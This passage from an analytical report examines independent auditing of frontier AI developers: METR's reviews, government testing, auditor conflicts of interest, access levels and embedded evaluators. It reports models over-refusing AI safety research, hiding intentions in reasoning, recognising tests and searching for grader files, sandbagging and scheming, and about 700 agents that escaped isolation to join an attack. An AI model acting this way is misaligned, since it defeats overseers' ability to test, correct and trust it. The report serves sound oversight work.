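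The pilot review also led to the most important correction in the three cases. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide an intention without giving it up. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in three of its models. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside Anthropic.

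For the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. Some of the answers showed that METR's concerns had been too strong. For example, METR had lacked information about whether the training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, and had rated this a significant issue. Anthropic then explained how it had scanned the tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of them, but people had checked those and found that they looked no worse than the rest. METR reduced the issue to minor.

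Anthropic had reported worrying results from a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

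Anthropic's revisions to this report resolved two significant issues that METR had raised. METR had wanted a clearer statement of which abilities a model would need for sabotage. It had also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on one stage of training, when a model could pick up bad goals in others.

The remaining issues would have taken more work to fix. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could often tell when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring, and wanted Anthropic to investigate. It also wanted Anthropic to rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously than by surveying 16 employees, and criticised the same survey again in May. Reviews of finished reports will tend to improve the writing more than the evidence, because a company can correct a sentence in an afternoon but has to take researchers off other projects to run a new experiment.

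### Fixes after government tests

Testers who attack a model's safeguards are more likely to get something fixed, because the developer can reproduce the weakness and check whether a fix works. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session in some circumstances. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Finding them required experience with both ordinary computer security and AI agents, which few people have.

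OpenAI also wrote that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering changes. In a similar account published that month, Anthropic said that government testers had examined its filters before and after release. It said that one weakness had led it to redesign part of the system, because a narrow patch would have left related weaknesses open.

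These are the developers' own accounts. Both companies had reason to make the partnership look successful, and neither published enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious the weaknesses were. But a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products, so it is reasonable to believe that the testers found flaws and that the companies made fixes. It is much less certain how many similar weaknesses remained, because the companies could fix only the ones someone had found.

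The UK institute also found in its tests that earlier Claude models often refused to help with research on AI safety. Anthropic's staff had seen such refusals too, but these had not significantly hindered the company's own research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less often, and privately explained the change to METR. The published review does not mention whether the UK tests prompted the change.

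According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member at the nonprofit evaluator spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses.

### Learning across companies

In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR reported that they too found new weaknesses. Someone who has attacked one company's monitoring knows better where to start at another, and can use that experience without revealing anyone's secrets.

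Confidentiality limits what else an auditor can pass on. During the pilot review, only a small team within METR could see Anthropic's material until the two organisations relaxed the rule. So an auditor may be able to ask one company a question that proved useful at another without being able to explain why it is asking. One way around this is to study several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each received a private report.

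An auditor who looks at the whole industry can also notice an assumption that a company has left unstated. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic considered the risk that a Claude model might sabotage research at another AI developer. METR pointed out that the argument for low risk depended partly on the assumption that no other major developer used Claude at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had stated this assumption in its 2025 report but left it out of the new one.

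Developers can learn from published reviews of other companies. Any developer planning a staff survey can use METR's criticisms to write better questions. METR also published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of how dangerous gpt-oss could be, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

But there is less evidence for the value of comparisons between companies than for the value of new facts or criticisms of an argument. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to May 2026 don't describe Anthropic adopting a practice because a rival did it better. That may have happened in private, and it may be uncommon while so few auditors have seen inside several companies. If the same few evaluators end up advising the whole industry, companies could pick up their blind spots as well as their good ideas.

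### Whether the companies needed to be told

Anthropic might have found these flaws without METR. Its own staff had reviewed all three reports, and METR saw those reviews or drafts of them, so some of METR's criticisms may have begun inside the company. For two of the clearest corrections, METR's contribution was to ask for information that Anthropic already had or could easily get. Someone at the company knew that one survey respondent had not answered, and staff could find out how its models had been trained.

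But internal checks had missed the errors until then, and companies can overlook simple things for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described the scale of the gap. Anthropic had listed such filters among its main protections in the February risk report, while the gap was still open.

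METR was reviewing the same report at the time, but only the section on automated R&D, and said it had not reviewed the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The case supports the idea that insiders miss things, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have done better. An auditor with a wider scope might have asked which traffic the filters covered, or accepted the company's description of them.

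The published cases may also be unusually favourable. The three reports came from one company, which volunteered for the reviews, and other developers may have received worse reviews in private. Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It kept this power over a later review of its August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

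The May review is some evidence against the worst version of this suspicion. Anthropic let METR publish the finding that a risk report did not support its own conclusion, and removed nothing from the review. But METR still agreed that the risk was very low. A company would find it much harder to publish a review in which the auditor concluded that its model was dangerous, and the cases so far don't show what would happen then.

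A public review can inform readers even if the company changes nothing in response. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have thought that 16 out of 16 surveyed staff had dismissed the danger. They would have learned from METR's review how little the survey could establish.

As feedback to the company, advice is valuable only if it affects a later decision. Anthropic had carried out the survey before either of METR's reviews, so it would be unfair to say that it ignored METR's criticism of the survey between March and May. The fair test is whether its later assessments rest on better evidence. Better evidence mattered more by August, because Anthropic's models had outgrown even its best task-based tests, according to a blog post on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in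 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

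## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). That makes it more independent than most accounting firms, which are paid by the companies they audit. But METR is not independent in every respect. Anthropic chose METR to review its reports and could choose someone else next time, and some of METR's staff have close personal ties to people at AI companies.

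Six kinds of dependence matter most:

- The developer selects the auditor, and so can pass over strict candidates without ever putting pressure on the one it picks.
- The developer pays the auditor, who would like the fee to continue.
- The developer can dismiss the auditor. This matters even when no money changes hands, because an evaluator without access has nothing to evaluate.
- The auditor does other business with the developer, as a supplier, customer or reseller, and could lose it after a harsh report.
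- The auditor or its staff own shares in the developer, and a bad report could make them less valuable.
- The auditor's staff have friends, partners or former colleagues at the developer, or hope to work there one day.

A rule against one conflict of interest does not remove the others. A developer barred from paying its auditor can still pick a friendly one, and an auditor that owns no shares in the developer may still want a consulting contract from it.

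Companies usually choose and pay the auditors of their own accounts, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. The AI companies that signed the White House accord are also due to hire their own auditors. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' reports comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state pollution board.

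Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely used them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored the results, but they lost.

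The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of them for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 as they were. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
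- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

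Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups. The table gives approximate shares of all pollution readings.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
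| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False passes | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors seem to have invented numbers that looked safe but not suspiciously good. For airborne dust, they put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that band. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, when 59% actually did.

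The formula from the incentive argument includes *q*, the chance that the auditor sees a lapse, and *r*, the chance that the auditor reports it. These figures give a rough value for the two combined. If auditors rarely reported a clean reading as dirty, they saw and reported about a third of violations under the old system and more than four-fifths under the new one. The low prices suggest that the auditee-pays model had lowered *q* as well as *r*, since an auditor who sells clean reports can save money by not looking.

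In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at those that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them were so far over the limit that they could cut a great deal and still exceed it. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the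 board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

#### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If the central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors but not checked their work, a plant could have secretly paid its auditor for a good report.

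The accuracy payments may have had an effect of their own. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The experiment is strong evidence that the package of reforms works, but only weak evidence for any single reform, such as pooling the auditors' fees.

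#### What carries over to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. A good reputation may therefore do little to protect an auditor from pressure by the developer that pays it. Limits on how long an auditor can keep a client may not be enough either. Gujarat had such a rule, but a firm known for leniency could always find another plant to audit.

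Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI auditing. A back-checker in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An AI back-checker could rerun a sample of requests for help with a virus. But no instrument measures the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's research, and two honest evaluators could give very different answers. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, and few organisations can assess a frontier model.

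The board could also enforce its rules. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of the plants. Without a regulator willing to do that, the plants might have ignored the honest reports.

### Credit ratings and the sale of advice

Credit ratings offer some evidence from a richer and more specialised industry. A company that borrows by selling bonds often pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

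Comparing ratings of the same companies rules out one agency having better clients as the explanation. But nobody assigned companies to the agencies at random, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, though it supports the same conclusion.

Auditors can also have a conflict of interest if they sell other services to the companies they audit. An auditor who also earns consulting fees from a client has more to lose by annoying it, and may end up judging its own advice. Partly for these reasons, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank Act restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they examine.

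Suppose a developer pays a consultancy to design its filters against biological weapons, and later hires the same consultancy to audit them. To report a serious flaw, the consultancy would have to admit that it had done its earlier job badly. Even honest auditors might miss the flaw, because they would share the assumptions that led their colleagues to make the mistake.

An auditor that gives feedback may later have to review its own advice. For example, if Anthropic adopts METR's suggestions for its next staff survey and METR reviews that survey, METR will be assessing something it helped design. But banning all advice would make audits much less useful to developers. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors say what is wrong and what would satisfy them, and leave the developer or another firm to design the solution. Even then, it would help to have a different auditor review the result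 occasionally.

### Why paying for violations can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show what could go wrong if auditors are paid for each violation they catch to make them less lenient.

In the model, the government requires AI companies to have an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a bad one never does, but the good auditor spends one unit more on tools and skilled staff. Companies can tell how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave.

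Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Companies with a good auditor behave safely to avoid being caught, so the auditor finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses the one unit it spent on auditing well. A bad auditor earns no bounty either, but has spent nothing. Auditors therefore learn not to invest in good audits, which lets companies learn that they can cut corners.

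Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. They call these payments "Vigilant Incentives". The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme if companies behave safely only when their auditor is good.

| | Bounty for each violation caught | Payment returned if a violation gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Good auditor | −1 | 0.2 |
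| Bad auditor | 0 | 0 |

The advance payment makes being a good auditor worthwhile as long as it exceeds the extra cost of being one. The accuracy payments in Gujarat were better than a bounty would have been for the same reason. An auditor could earn the top rate for correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

The recommended payments give auditors little reason to improve if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, because even a good auditor will often miss something and lose the payment. In simulations, some auditors stayed bad even where better ones would have made companies act safely. The payments can also lead to too much caution about technologies with small risks.

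The biggest difficulty is that the government has to find out what the auditor missed. In the model, it does this by monitoring AI incidents. That might work for everyday failures, but taking back an auditor's fee after a catastrophe would be too late. For rare and severe risks, the government would need something closer to Gujarat's back-checks, with a second team repeating part of the audit before anything goes wrong.

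### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would embed evaluators in the company with nearly the same access as employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes attacking models, testing their safeguards and looking for signs of bad intentions. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

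Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but will pay for the work directly because, it says, neither source exists yet.

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could upset its own clients as well as Anthropic. This gives Accenture a reason to avoid bad news, much like an adviser who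 has to judge its own advice.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and took independence to mean that they own no shares in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may pass this test as a company. But the people who run its Claude business, or the evaluation team, could depend on Anthropic much more than the firm as a whole does. A better test would look at who at Accenture can influence the evaluators' findings or careers, and what they would lose if Anthropic left.

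Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic appoints the outside reviewers of its risk reports. These reviewers are supposed to be free of major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic itself judges whether a particular contract or friendship counts as major.

### Whether METR is a real check

METR does not have Accenture's consulting business, but its independence is also disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators "such as METR", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, for four reasons.

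Personal ties are the most serious concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Curi adds that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

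Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

The third objection concerns METR's finances. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Its philanthropic money isn't fully separate from Anthropic either. METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR seems to have mostly ended its direct connection with the grant-maker, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

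Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The ties can still be harmful, even if this explains why they exist.

A better reply is that readers can check METR's work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made this argument nine days later, though not in response to Gyges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult questions. They could also see more easily which evaluators were too friendly to the companies.

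METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey supports this reply. Anyone can check METR's criticism of the answer options, and its validity doesn't depend on who METR's friends are. METR also published its judgment that the report's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that METR provides at least some check.

But the reply works only when the evidence is public. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in October can publish their findings without a company veto, though Anthropic can still remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement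 on the kind of question where friendships could affect it.

Gyges is right that METR is not like a bank supervisor, and publishing evidence does nothing to stop Anthropic from dismissing METR. A public dismissal would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but Anthropic could also let the arrangement lapse quietly. The objection about size depends on METR's task, because a few people can examine one risk report well but can't watch everything that a company of thousands does.

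METR's weaknesses are mostly personal, while Accenture's are mostly commercial. If both reached the same conclusion from separate work, it would be more convincing than either report alone. But Anthropic picked both, so their agreement could not rule out that the company had avoided stricter evaluators.

### Who else could pay

An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't need the developer's money. But donors can have interests of their own, as Gyges points out about Coefficient Giving, and could sway the evaluator. A donor who invests in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while one who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might prefer alarming ones. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members give heavily to work on AI risk. Philanthropy may also provide too little money. Anthropic's planned investment alone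 averages at least $200 million a year, or twenty times METR's RAND grant.

An insurer that pays for an audit wants an accurate answer, as investors do when they pay for a credit rating, but it cares only about losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $300 million, as OpenAI's reportedly does, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $300 million or $30 billion. Insurers are also mostly avoiding AI risks, so they are unlikely to fund many audits soon.

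A government could pay for audits from taxes or a compulsory levy on developers. It could also select the auditors and stop developers from dismissing them, which no private funder can do without the developers' consent. This would come closest to the bank supervision that Amodei described. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and it may depend on their products, so its auditors could face political rather than commercial pressure. In September 2026, the US government also showed little sign of wanting this role. A White House official told Curi that the top companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted.

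In a pooled system, developers would pay into a shared fund, which a separate body would use to hire auditors. This is the closest match to the Gujarat experiment, provided that the separate body also assigns auditors to developers. If Anthropic paid into a pool but still selected its own evaluators, they would have nearly as much reason to please it as they do now. The fee would also have to cover the real cost of the work, which in Gujarat meant paying auditors almost twice the market price.

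A pool for frontier AI would have very few contributors, and they could weaken the auditors by agreeing to contribute less. A company that expected bad results could also refuse to join. A law could prevent both problems by setting a levy and requiring every frontier developer to pay it.

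## What the auditor is allowed to see

An independent auditor can still miss a lapse if the developer doesn't show it the relevant evidence. In the formula from the incentive argument, access mainly affects *q*, the chance that the auditor sees a lapse. Access also affects feedback, because auditors who see only what customers see are unlikely to tell the developer much it doesn't already know.

In early 2024, most outside testers could only send a model requests and read its replies, which researchers call black-box access. That year, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little for an audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so a model that passes may still fail on a request nobody thought to try. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, and they learn little about why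 a failure happened.

Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access, meaning they could inspect and modify the model itself. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a request would most weaken a refusal, instead of guessing. They also wanted auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

### Four steps of access

Each level of access lets an auditor check claims they couldn't check at the level below. A company that claims its model won't help anyone grow a dangerous virus could offer an auditor four levels of access.

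An auditor can check whether the public product refuses 97% of a given set of requests by querying it, but not by reading only the company's published summary.

The company might also claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help, even without its safeguards. This matters if someone steals the weights or a customer gets around the filters. The auditor can't check the claim using the public product, because a refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards block the answer, so the auditor needs a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biosecurity and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request.

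Third, the company might claim that it removed instructions for growing viruses from the training data. If the model gives poor answers even without safeguards, it may not have been trained on the material, or it may be underperforming on purpose. An auditor who can search the training data can check the claim directly. An auditor with access to the model's internals can test for deliberate underperformance by training the model further and seeing whether a hidden ability appears. Reading the model's chain of thought also gives some evidence. OpenAI let several organisations do this and wrote that it helped them identify cases of deliberate underperformance and scheming.

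Finally, the company might claim that its filters cover all its traffic, or that no one overruled a colleague who had doubts about the release. The auditor can't confirm such claims from the weights and needs records, documents and conversations with staff. When Anthropic's biological filters missed some contractors' chats for almost a year, a tester using the public product could not have noticed. For the 2025 pilot review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

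A developer doesn't have to grant these levels of access in order. It could show an auditor its board minutes but withhold the weights, or do the reverse. The term "deep access" therefore means little until someone specifies which claims the auditor could check. Casper and colleagues wanted every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company the audit covers.

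| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Recommended baseline for frontier AI, and the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
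| AAL-3 | Less than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

For example, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept the company's word that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the tested model with records of what is running on the company's servers. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that someone had falsified the records.

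The levels make it harder for a company to pass off a light check as a thorough one, if readers look at the level as well as the word "audited". A single level can still hide gaps, because an auditor might check a company's security in depth but accept its description of the training data without checking it.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They suggest automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight, extra reviews after major releases and incidents, and deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture.

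### Why deception is harder to rule out than error

Suppose a car factory accidentally fits a faulty exhaust part to 5% of its cars. An inspector who tests 60 cars chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if every car pollutes too much on the road and has software like Volkswagen's, which cleans up the exhaust during a test, the inspector could test every car and find nothing wrong.

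Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The results came out in 2014, but regulators needed more than a year of questions and further tests to get the company to admit what it had done.

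The road tests worked because they measured the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. More of the usual laboratory tests would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer.

A developer can exploit the limits of an audit to hide a deliberate lapse. Suppose an auditor may examine half of the places where a lapse could occur, and spots 90% of the lapses there. For an honest mistake, which could be anywhere, *q* in the formula is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A developer that knows where the auditor will look can put a deliberate lapse somewhere else, which makes *q* zero. Letting the auditor examine 80% of the places would raise *q* to 0.72 for an honest mistake but leave it at zero for a deliberate lapse, as long as the developer could still put the lapse in the remaining 20%.

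An auditor who wants to catch deception has to be unpredictable. It helps to choose which records to inspect, arrive without warning and use evidence that the developer created for another purpose, such as electricity bills. To deceive the auditor, the developer would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that cheated on the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Its behaviour may then mislead the developer as well as the auditor. However, an auditor can copy a model and rerun the same test thousands of times with small changes, which a car inspector can't do with a car.

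### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, sometimes with less than a week to examine it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published by the evaluator Apollo Research on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons why this access is too late and too narrow.

Companies use models internally long before they release them, and a model that worked against its developer could do serious damage during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the precautions around a model, including whether the company monitors every copy and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

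Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which grew out of OpenAI's testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. A tester who received one finished model and ran it alone would have had little chance of discovering what hundreds of copies could do together on OpenAI's servers.

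#### When a model recognises a test

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 tests for sabotage without misbehaving. If the tests are representative of ordinary use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. If it recognises all of them, the perfect score puts no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. In practice the auditor doesn't know what share the model recognised.

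In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the test would score them. These figures are a year old and compare different models, so they don't establish a steady trend. More worryingly, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and rarer when they added it, which suggests that the models behaved well partly because they recognised the test.

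Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to model internals. An auditor who can read a model's reasoning can at least set aside the tests that the model openly identifies as tests. With access to the internals, researchers may also be able to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and rerun the test. Neither method is conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

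#### Would someone on the inside have noticed?

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators should be embedded in the developer, with access equivalent to an employee's. It has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

The argument that final tests miss a lot is strong, but it is less clear that embedded evaluators would catch what those tests miss. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider could expect, and they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator whose only job is to look for misbehaviour might notice warning signs that busy engineers overlook, but so far this is a hope based on the general case for outside feedback.

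Regular inspections are a middle way, and could cover internal models without embedding an evaluator at the developer. For its risk report in early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of the four participating companies, including their raw chains of thought, and received non-public information on how each company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for new releases. But an inspector who comes twice a year has to rely on the records the company has kept, while an embedded evaluator can watch an incident unfold and ask about it the same day.

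### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR evaluators at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

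OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each has its own subject and limits. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Team and time | What it may examine | Main limits |
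|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Presumably closed where those teams have no access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Free to talk only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
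| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Saved versions of a model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts | First phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", but most observers agree that OpenAI has not yet provided it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

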